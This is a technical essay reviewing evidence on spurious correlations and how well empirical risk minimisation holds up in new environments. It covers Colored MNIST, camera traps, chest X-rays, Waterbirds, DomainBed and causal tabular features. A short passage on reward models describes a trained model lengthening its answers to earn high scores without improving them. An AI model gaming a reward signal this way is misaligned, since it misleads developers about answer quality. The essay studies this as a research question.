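Arjovsky and colleagues built the original coloured-digit test, Colored MNIST. A random quarter of its labels are wrong. Colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. As calculated earlier, the rule with the fewest training errors follows colour, so it is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test environment.

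The 2019 results for trained networks, averaged over ten runs, are close to this prediction.

| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone (calculated) | 75 | 75 |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the highest expected accuracy any rule could achieve on new pictures from these environments, so the network had probably memorised some of its training pictures. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it still made some use of shape. If it read every digit correctly, it followed colour in about 89% of the test pictures where colour and shape disagreed.

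The greyscale network was trained on the same digits and noisy labels but without colour, and its accuracy hardly changed between environments, which shows that colour caused the failure.

IRM's result looks less secure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* reran the test, choosing each method's settings by accuracy on the training environments, and both ERM and IRM had 10.0% accuracy in the reversed environment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) considered many possible colour assignments instead of one test environment, and put the worst-case error at about 95% for ERM, 65% for IRM and 25% for a greyscale classifier.

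### Adding a reversed environment

The variant mentioned under premise 4 adds a third training environment. The first column of the table gives the percentage of pictures whose colour matches the label, which is always 10% in the test environment. The last column assumes that each training environment supplies the same amount of data.

| Training environments | ERM test accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the best pooled rule (%) |
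|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 26.5 | 10 (follows colour) |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 16.3 | 10 (follows colour) |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 52.6 | 75 (follows shape) |

Including one environment with the spurious correlation reversed closed a little over half of the gap between 26.5% accuracy and 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. These figures somewhat overstate ERM's performance, because the experimenters chose the settings using held-out pictures from the test environment.

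The remaining 22 points have a different cause from the original failure. With the reversed environment included, colour matches the label in only 63% of the pooled pictures, so the best pooled rule follows shape, but the network hadn't found that rule. A method that minimises the largest error among the training environments reached 71.4% on the same data, so the data contained enough information to do much better.

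Colored MNIST shows that ERM can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary data contain such a cue. The same work includes a test somewhat closer to ordinary data, made by rearranging existing pictures. The task is to separate dogs, guitars, houses and people from elephants, giraffes and horses. In one environment, the first group appears as cartoons and the second as paintings. A second environment swaps the styles, and a third contains photographs.

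ERM was 97.6% accurate on the photographs but only 31.2% and 42.8% accurate on the other two environments when each was left out of training. Unfamiliar pictures alone should push accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, so scores this far below 50% suggest that the network was relying on style. In a similar test, the cue was which of two photograph collections a picture came from, a difference few people would notice. ERM scored 37.9% and 47.1% when the collections swapped roles.

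### Animals at unfamiliar locations

Camera traps offer a more natural test, since nobody arranged the backgrounds to mislead a network. In the 2018 experiment described at the start, error rose from 19% at familiar locations to 41% at new ones. Beery and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out some simpler explanations. All 20 cameras were in the American Southwest, so the species were the same, and the mix of species was similar in the two test sets. At the familiar locations, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, so that the training and test pictures covered the same seasons.

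More training pictures from the same locations hardly improved accuracy at new ones. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Rough trend lines suggest that a species needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at familiar ones. Premise 1 of the general argument would predict this.

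The network probably relied partly on the background, but the experiment doesn't isolate this as the cause of the gap. Cropping the pictures narrowed the gap without closing it, but cropping also enlarges the animal in the picture, which could reduce errors by itself. Some animals also appeared in unfamiliar poses. Later work often attributes such errors to the background. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), for example, describes such models as linking species with a station's scenery and lighting instead of with the animals.

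The failure also depends on the task. A detector that only had to locate the animals had a mean average precision (a standard detection score) of about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. When it could use several frames from the same visit, the two scores were nearly equal, at around 85%.

Later results vary widely. According to *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, a model trained on pictures from the United States was 81.8% accurate on Canadian pictures of the same species, and another reached 90% on 23,868 pictures from 227 separate stations in Gabon. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites an evaluation in which camera-trap platforms, tested on their users' own pictures, generally found a low to moderate share of each species' pictures. The evaluators concluded that most users would still need to check the predictions.

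### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

The evidence about the cause is better for chest X-rays, because researchers changed the strength of the cue themselves. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

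A network trained to detect pneumonia on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Most of the apparent advantage behind the pooled network's score of 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861 on the same test, because pneumonia is much more common at Mount Sinai. Within a single hospital, the pooled network did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, with 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH.

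A separate network identified the hospital that produced more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but most other regions of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

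These networks show only that the cue was available. To test whether a pneumonia network would use it, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
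|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly vanished when disease rates were equal across hospitals. It grew when the rates differed in either direction, so the link between hospital and disease caused the gap.

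The link may also have made the networks worse at Indiana, but the evidence for this is weaker. The AUC there fell from 0.732 to as low as 0.641, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for those two figures overlap. Of the three ordinary networks, the one trained on the original pooled data, with its natural difference in rates, had the highest Indiana AUC, at 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the network trained only on Mount Sinai data and 0.725 for the one trained only on NIH data. Those confidence intervals are wide too. Still, pooling is not necessarily a mistake when an unstable cue inflates the score on familiar data.

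Testing at another hospital won't expose every cue of this kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube. The tube would predict a collapsed lung well at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but not in an emergency department where nobody has been treated yet.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Waterbirds, a 2019 test dataset, consists of birds cut out of real photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

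*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun in which ERM averaged 84.1% and scored 69.1% on the worst group. The best method that used no group labels raised the worst-group score to 91.0%. Another method changed only how the final layer turned the network's features into class scores, and it reached 90.1%. The ERM network had evidently learned features that identify the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to other features.

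The backgrounds were pasted in, so a difference in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land can be attributed to them. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a less direct measure of their effect because it also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two classes. Retraining the final layer with the classes in equal proportions raised worst-group accuracy to 76.3%, so class imbalance probably explains some of the gap.

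The same comparison is useful for the other datasets in that work. All the networks in the table were pretrained on large general collections of images or text. The last column gives worst-group accuracy after retraining the final layer with balanced classes.

| Dataset and task | Suspected cue or group | Average (%) | Worst group (%) | Worst group, balanced classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 84.1 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
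| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 95.0 | 57.6 | 69.6 |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 81.0 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 85.4 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| CheXpert: chest X-rays | Demographic group | 88.6 | 41.7 | 74.6 |

The chest X-rays have the largest gap, but it is weak evidence that the network relied on a spurious cue. Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by 33 points without using any information about the groups. Much of the original failure may have occurred because some diagnoses are rare and the network seldom predicts them.

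ERM's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers choose among training runs. On CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% under one selection procedure. Another procedure gave a higher average, 92.3%, but a much lower worst-group accuracy, 48.0%.

### Cues in language models and reward models

The MultiNLI and CivilComments results come from BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by current standards. In MultiNLI, the model classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can often classify a pair correctly from one such word alone.

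Class balancing made no difference to the worst group in MultiNLI, which rules out class imbalance as an explanation. But the test doesn't prove that negation words cause the errors. People wrote these sentences without matching them for difficulty, and sentences with "never" may be harder to compare for other reasons. Negation can also be relevant to the right answer. A stronger test would add or remove a negation word without changing the relation between the sentences, and check whether the prediction changes.

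The grammatical form of a sentence could mislead a language model in a similar way. If nearly all the geography questions in its training data follow one grammatical pattern, that pattern helps predict that the answer is a place, and the model might name a place whenever it sees the pattern. This could cause poor accuracy on rephrased questions, but so could difficulty with the new wording. Replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the pattern would distinguish these causes, because a model that still named a place could only be relying on the pattern.

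The same problem arises in reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use their scores to train other models. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs, and the reward model's estimate of which content is better matches their choice in 65%. If the two signals err independently, length is right and content wrong in 24.5% of pairs, while the reverse is true in 19.5%. The rule with the fewest errors therefore follows length, just as the best pooled rule in Colored MNIST follows colour. An agreeable tone could have the same effect as length.

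The shift would come from using the reward model to train another model. A model trained to earn high scores can make its answers longer without making them better, which breaks the link between length and quality that the reward model learned. High scores for long answers don't alone show that the reward model rewards length itself, since long answers often contain more information. Padding an answer with repetition and scoring it again would test the effect of length directly.

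### Vision-language models in a new region

A model can fail in new environments even after pretraining on a very large collection, which might be expected to show it most animals against most backgrounds. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) added a small trainable component to CLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned at the start, and trained it on camera-trap pictures from Africa. Accuracy was 84.77% on African pictures and 16.17% on American ones.

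That drop is about three times as large as the one Beery and colleagues found with the same species in a single region. Much of the difference may come from the species, because many of the animals in the American pictures don't live in Africa and so were missing from the model's camera-trap training data. Scenery, lighting and species all changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one mattered.

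Santamaria and colleagues attribute the fall partly to models depending only on visual features. They had a second model describe each picture in words and combined the descriptions with the image features. They report that this improved accuracy by 30% for BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biological data. This result doesn't settle the cause either, because a description of an animal's coat and ears should help with an unfamiliar species as much as with an unfamiliar background.

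### When the labels come from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supplies the labels, which in the earlier examples came from people or were extracted automatically from reports they wrote. Researchers fine-tune the weaker model, the teacher, on a small labelled dataset and use it to label a larger one. They then fine-tune a stronger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, and the student often ends up more accurate than the teacher. The procedure is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

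Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked what happens when minority groups are scarce in either dataset. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ its share of the student's unlabelled data and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data. In the simplest case of their regression model, the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the unlabelled dataset is very large. Their errors are then proportional to

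$$\text{teacher: } p + m(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation, and $p$ grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the groups and is at least 2. The table gives an example with $p = 2$, $m = 50$ and a balanced test set.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
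|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 9 |

If the teacher learned from unbalanced data, balancing the student's data makes the student worse. A teacher's labels are most reliable for a mix of cases like the one it trained on, so the added minority cases are ones it labels badly. In the last row, the teacher is sound, and the mismatch in data alone makes the student worse than its teacher.

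This failure differs from the one in the thermometer example, where ERM failed even with unlimited data. In this model, the group feature adds no information about the target once the stable features are known, so the best predictor ignores it. The errors come from having too few labelled examples, and the common factor omitted from the table shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

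Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, using teacher-student pairs drawn from five pretrained image models. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a final layer. The student's gain over its teacher changed as the formulas predict. When the teacher's data were balanced, the gain grew as the minority's share of the unlabelled data rose. When the teacher's data had the original imbalance, with a minority of 5% or less, the gain shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

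Retraining the student on only the labels it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 21% in relative terms. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data balanced, the confidence filter tended to discard minority pictures, which brought the mix of groups in the student's data closer to that in the teacher's.

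The experimenters set the minority shares themselves, so the shares caused the changes in the student's gain. But these results are for image classifiers with fixed features, and a language model that updates all its weights on a weaker model's labels could behave differently.

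## When ERM generalises to new environments all the same

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight methods designed to generalise to new environments and found that none did systematically better. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images, including Colored MNIST and Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. Each collection has several environments, and a method trains on all but one, then classifies images from the one left out.

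Earlier papers had used different networks and different ways of choosing settings, so a high score could come from the tuning instead of the method. In DomainBed every method used the same networks and had 20 random settings to try for each test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. Their ERM also beat the best published average accuracy on four of the collections:

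| Collection | Best earlier result (%) | ERM in DomainBed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65.5 | 67.5 |

ERM's lead on PACS and VLCS is probably partly due to the smaller network used in most earlier work, so the comparison under equal conditions is more informative. DomainBed later grew to include 14 methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that most previously reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

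ERM can match its rivals without generalising well. It misclassified about a third of the Office-Home pictures, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that large performance gaps between familiar and new environments persist in WILDS, a suite of ten real-world datasets.

### New features and altered correlations

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that Colored MNIST differs from the other six datasets in that its environments change how images relate to labels. In the others, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have.

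A correlation shift is a change in how features correlate with labels. A diversity shift introduces features that were absent from the training data, as when a model trained on photographs and paintings is tested on sketches. A new environment can involve both. For example, a new camera-trap location has new scenery, and what the network learned about the old scenery may still mislead it.

The argument against ERM is about correlation shift. When a network is tested on sketches after training only on other kinds of pictures, the main difficulty is that sketches are new to it, and a method that removes spurious correlations has no obvious advantage. Training on more varied images helps more. The DomainBed networks for ordinary pictures had already been pretrained on a large general image collection, and during training the software randomly cropped the pictures, changed their colours and turned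 some of them grey. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes pretraining without labels or skipping pretraining, and testing on several new environments at once, to measure generalisation more precisely.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* makes a similar distinction between benchmarks. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have a simple spurious signal that shifts strongly, which favours specialised methods. Shifts in DomainBed-style data are usually subtler and involve many dimensions at once.

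*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that the best predictor for the training data is optimal in every environment if that data contains every combination of causal and spurious factors. The proof assumes that each input has one prediction that is best everywhere. Cows and camels meet this assumption if the animal determines the label, so a few cows on sand are enough in principle. For the coloured digits, every combination of digit and colour appears in training, but the assumption fails because the wrong labels make the best prediction for a red 8 differ between environments.

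### All features against causal features

Tabular data about people are a better place to look for correlation shift, since Liu and colleagues found that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ explained most of the large falls in accuracy there. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics to test whether models that use only the causes of the target hold up better in new environments than models that use all the features.

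They sorted the features by hand, after consulting published research, government sources and a doctor:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal set contains all of the causal features. It adds features that plausibly affect the target and features that affect it but may also respond to it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target.

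In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, education and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal. The sets differ greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
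| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on these sets, including tree ensembles, neural networks, and IRM and related methods. They selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and new ones, within statistical error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and models trained on only the causal features came last.

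Using only causal features did not reduce the fall in accuracy between environments either, except in the hospital mortality task, where the models simply predicted the more common outcome. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more with causal features than with all features.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, the counterpart of the thermometer. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks, although one would expect them to reduce it. On their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in familiar environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones.

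IRM and similar methods did not outperform ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks that had enough training environments for them. Algorithms that try to find causes from the data alone seldom returned any. One algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

Part of this outcome has little to do with stability. Five features out of 7,491 are unlikely to predict much, and in seven tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common label. Nastl and Hardt partly addressed this by drawing 500 random subsets of features for each task. Hardly any significantly beat the full set, and the few that did were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Those few subsets all lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests,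 which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". The worst-case guarantee for the causal predictor holds only if the table includes every cause of the target, the mechanism behind the target stays fixed, and the other variables can change by any amount. They doubt that ordinary tables meet these conditions. In their simulations, the causal features did best only after a strong shift.

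Their tentative explanation is that if each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, the classifier that is best in one is best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs (covariate shift), but not in general. The coloured-digit environments are also positive reweightings of one another, since every combination of digit, colour and label occurs in each, but the best classifier in one predicts the label from colour, and the best in another predicts the opposite label from the same colour.

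### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues replied by examining Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target shifts between environments, for three tasks in which the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Race and place of birth, the unstable "causes" of income mentioned under premise 3, come from this comparison. In predicting public health coverage, age and difficulties with memory and eyesight were among the supposed causes that shifted most. Many of the features outside the causal sets hardly shifted.

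If so, the models with all features did better because they had more stable information, and restricting a model to the "causal" features removed much of that information while keeping unstable features. In that case, the study doesn't test what happens when a model drops its unstable features. I think this reply is right about the theory but less reassuring in practice, because Nastl and Hardt chose their causal features carefully, using the kind of knowledge a modeller would have, and still didn't identify the stable ones.

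In the simulation mentioned earlier, where the regression on all features lost once the non-causal relation changed sign, Machlanski and colleagues used the equation

$$Y = aX + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + N$$

where $X$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the others, $N$ is noise of variance 1, and $s$ is 1 in training and −1 after the reversal. The equation also gives the crossover. Let $V$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$, and suppose that $\mathbf{r}$ is independent of $X$. With unlimited data, the risks are

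$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2 V, \qquad X \text{ alone: } 1 + s^2 V$$

These are equal at $s = \tfrac12$, so the unstable link has to lose half its strength before $X$ alone is the better choice. In the thermometer example, the loss had to be about 70%.

Strictly, $\mathbf{r}$ is a cause with an unstable effect, because it helps to generate $Y$ in this equation. The test therefore shows the harm done by instability but provides little evidence about causation.

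### When a hidden cause shifts

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *When Shift Happens*. They suppose that a variable missing from the data affects both the features and the target, and that its distribution differs between environments. In the food stamps example, this variable might be a state's economic policy, which influences both household income and who receives help. The relation between the target and even its genuine causes then changes from one environment to another.

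Suppose that the environments are university courses, $X$ is a student's hours of study, $Y$ is the student's mark and $U$ is how easy the course is. All are measured relative to an average, and nobody records $U$. Students on easy courses study less and get higher marks:

$$X = -U + N_X, \qquad Y = X + 3U + N_Y$$

Both noise terms have variance 1. Within any course, an extra unit of study raises the mark by 1. When three equally large courses with $U$ equal to −3, 0 and 3 are pooled, the variance of $X$ is 7 and its covariance with $Y$ is −11. ERM's coefficient is therefore −1.57, so more study predicts a lower mark.

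The following table compares ERM with a rule that uses the correct effect of study, $\hat Y = X$, and with a rule that also uses the course's average hours, $\bar X$, to infer how easy the course is.

| Rule | Risk in training | Risk in a new course, $U = 1$ | Risk in a new course, $U = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on $X$: $\hat Y = -1.57X$ | 8.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Correct effect of study: $\hat Y = X$ | 55 | 10 | 325 |
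| With course average: $\hat Y = X - 3\bar X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ERM estimates the effect of studying incorrectly, but it predicts far better than the correct effect does unless the course is close to average difficulty, because its coefficient uses hours of study as a proxy for the missing variable. The third rule predicts much better than either, and it needs information about the environment that a single fixed relation between $X$ and $Y$ leaves out.

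Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of this type. Ordinary regression on $X$ got the direction wrong, and IRM and two other specialised methods behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs recovered the right direction, and adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved the predictions further. This would explain why non-causal features helped in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The spoken English column, which reduced the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, may have worked the same way.

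The general theorem is less convincing. According to it, when there is a hidden common cause, the information a prediction carries about the target equals the information the features carry within each environment, minus whatever the predictor fails to use. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if each is an equality. The course example violates the formula, since hours of study carry half a bit of information about marks within a course and roughly three times as much in the pooled data.

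The paper's evidence that hidden causes shift in real tabular data also has a problem. On seven of eight datasets, it estimates that the environment provides about 1.9 to 2.1 units of information about the outcome once the features are known. The outcomes are binary, so the true figure can't exceed one bit.

The study also compared ERM with specialised training methods on the eight datasets. The ERM models included XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, and a plain neural network. The specialised methods included Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors, and VREx, which penalises differences in risk between training environments.

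| Method | Accuracy, familiar environments (%) | Accuracy, new environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 63.1 |

These figures are averages over five random settings, which disadvantages methods that depend on a well-chosen penalty. IRM and VREx did poorly even in familiar environments, so bad settings may explain much of the gap. Slides for the 2026 version, *When Shifts Happen*, give 80.9% for the neural network in new environments, 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM. The order is the same, but I wouldn't rely much on the size of the differences.

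The results by feature set also qualify Nastl and Hardt's ranking a little. In new environments, the neural network was 69.7% accurate with the causal features, 73.8% with the arguably causal ones and 73.3% with all features. XGBoost was 69.9%, 76.7% and 77.0% accurate, respectively. Restricting the models to the few certain causes lowered accuracy by several points, but dropping only the features that clearly weren't causes hardly changed it.

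### Accuracy on the line

When many models train on the same data, their accuracy in a new environment often rises roughly linearly with their accuracy in familiar ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found this pattern in satellite pictures, wildlife pictures, variants of two standard image collections, and a synthetic task of judging an object's pose.

The usual definition first converts accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy is on the line if, for some slope $a$ and small $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

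$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

Many researchers took a rising line, where models that score higher in familiar environments also score higher in new ones, as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. They reasoned that if models got their high scores from a cue that fails elsewhere, the best models in familiar environments would be the worst in new ones.

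This inference is incomplete, as the coloured digits show. A classifier can follow colour in some fraction of cases and the digit's shape in the rest. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training pictures, and shape agrees with it in 75% of pictures in every environment.

| Share of cases decided by colour | Accuracy in training (%) | New environment, colour agrees in 78% | New environment, colour agrees in 10% |
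|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Half | 80 | 76.5 | 42.5 |
| All | 85 | 78 | 10 |

The classifiers are the same in both new environments. As training accuracy rises, accuracy in the new environment rises if the correlation has only weakened and falls if it has reversed. A rising line therefore shows that relying on colour didn't hurt in that environment, but the classifiers may still rely on it. Accuracy can also be much lower than in training even when the line rises, as long as it drops for all the classifiers.

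### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* criticises the benchmarks on this basis. For a test to be useful, the spurious correlation has to reverse, or its signal has to become weak enough relative to its noise, which is the same condition given with the linear example. For the coloured digits, that means agreement below 75%. When the condition holds, accuracy on the line disappears.

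Salaudeen and three colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well. They examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend tests built around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the old correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) also reports their advice against averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide the result from a benchmark that does test for spurious correlations when several others don't.

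This is a good reason not to read DomainBed as evidence that ERM ignores spurious features, but it doesn't show that harmful shifts are common. If correlations seldom reverse in new hospitals and new states, the benchmarks may represent ordinary use quite well and still be useless for judging what happens when one does.

A benchmark can also lack a line without being a good test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy in training environments and accuracy in new ones negative. A search for benchmarks without a line might therefore find some where the cause is noise.

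### What the average hides

Part of a benchmark may contain harmful shifts even if, across the whole benchmark, models that are more accurate in familiar environments are also more accurate in new ones. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a method called OODSelect to look for such parts. They trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which models classified each test example correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a preset size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in familiar environments, and measured that correlation on models not used in the search.

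The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3, their threshold for an inverse relation.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest inverse subset | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
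| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with some conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. At one camera-trap location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 pictures that included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

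Any search for bad cases will find some, so the result has to be checked against controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method isn't just finding hard pictures. The inverse correlation also held, though more weakly, when the search and the check used different families of network.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that match images with text and were not deliberately trained on these datasets. On the selected subsets, the ones that did better in familiar environments also did better in new ones, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This counts against the wrong-label explanation, because wrong labels should have affected these models too.

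A correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. The X-ray subset is also hard to describe, because one category of lung-lining condition made up 68% of it, not much more than the 61% in the full test set. I think the result is good evidence that the rising line conceals groups of cases with the opposite trend, and weaker evidence that spurious features cause that trend. The published abstract is also fairly cautious, and says that the overall correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging.

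The cause is clearer when researchers control the cue. In a text-classification test from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a cue about an actor was correlated with the label in training. ERM was 87.0% accurate when the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% when the cue was absent and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. IRM's figures were 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. ERM has the higher simple average, 73.4% to 70.4%, but its worst result is almost ten points lower than IRM's.

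### More varied training environments

ERM can also succeed when its training data weaken the spurious correlation. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences among the training environments push ERM towards the stable predictor. With the usual Colored MNIST training environments, ERM was 28.3% accurate in the test environment, where the colour correlation is reversed. When they raised the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label from 20% to 50% in one of the two training environments, test accuracy rose to 49.5%.

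They also swapped only the colours in the test pictures, which measures reliance on colour directly. The swap changed ERM's accuracy in that test environment by 56.5 points after training on the more similar environments and by 27.2 points after training on the more different ones.

The measurements are useful, but differences between environments can't explain ERM's results, because ERM is trained only on the pooled data. It would learn the same predictor if colour disagreed with the label 30% of the time in both training environments. The difference between the two tests is that colour agreed with the label in 85% of the pooled pictures in the first and 70% in the second, which is below the 75% that shape achieves.

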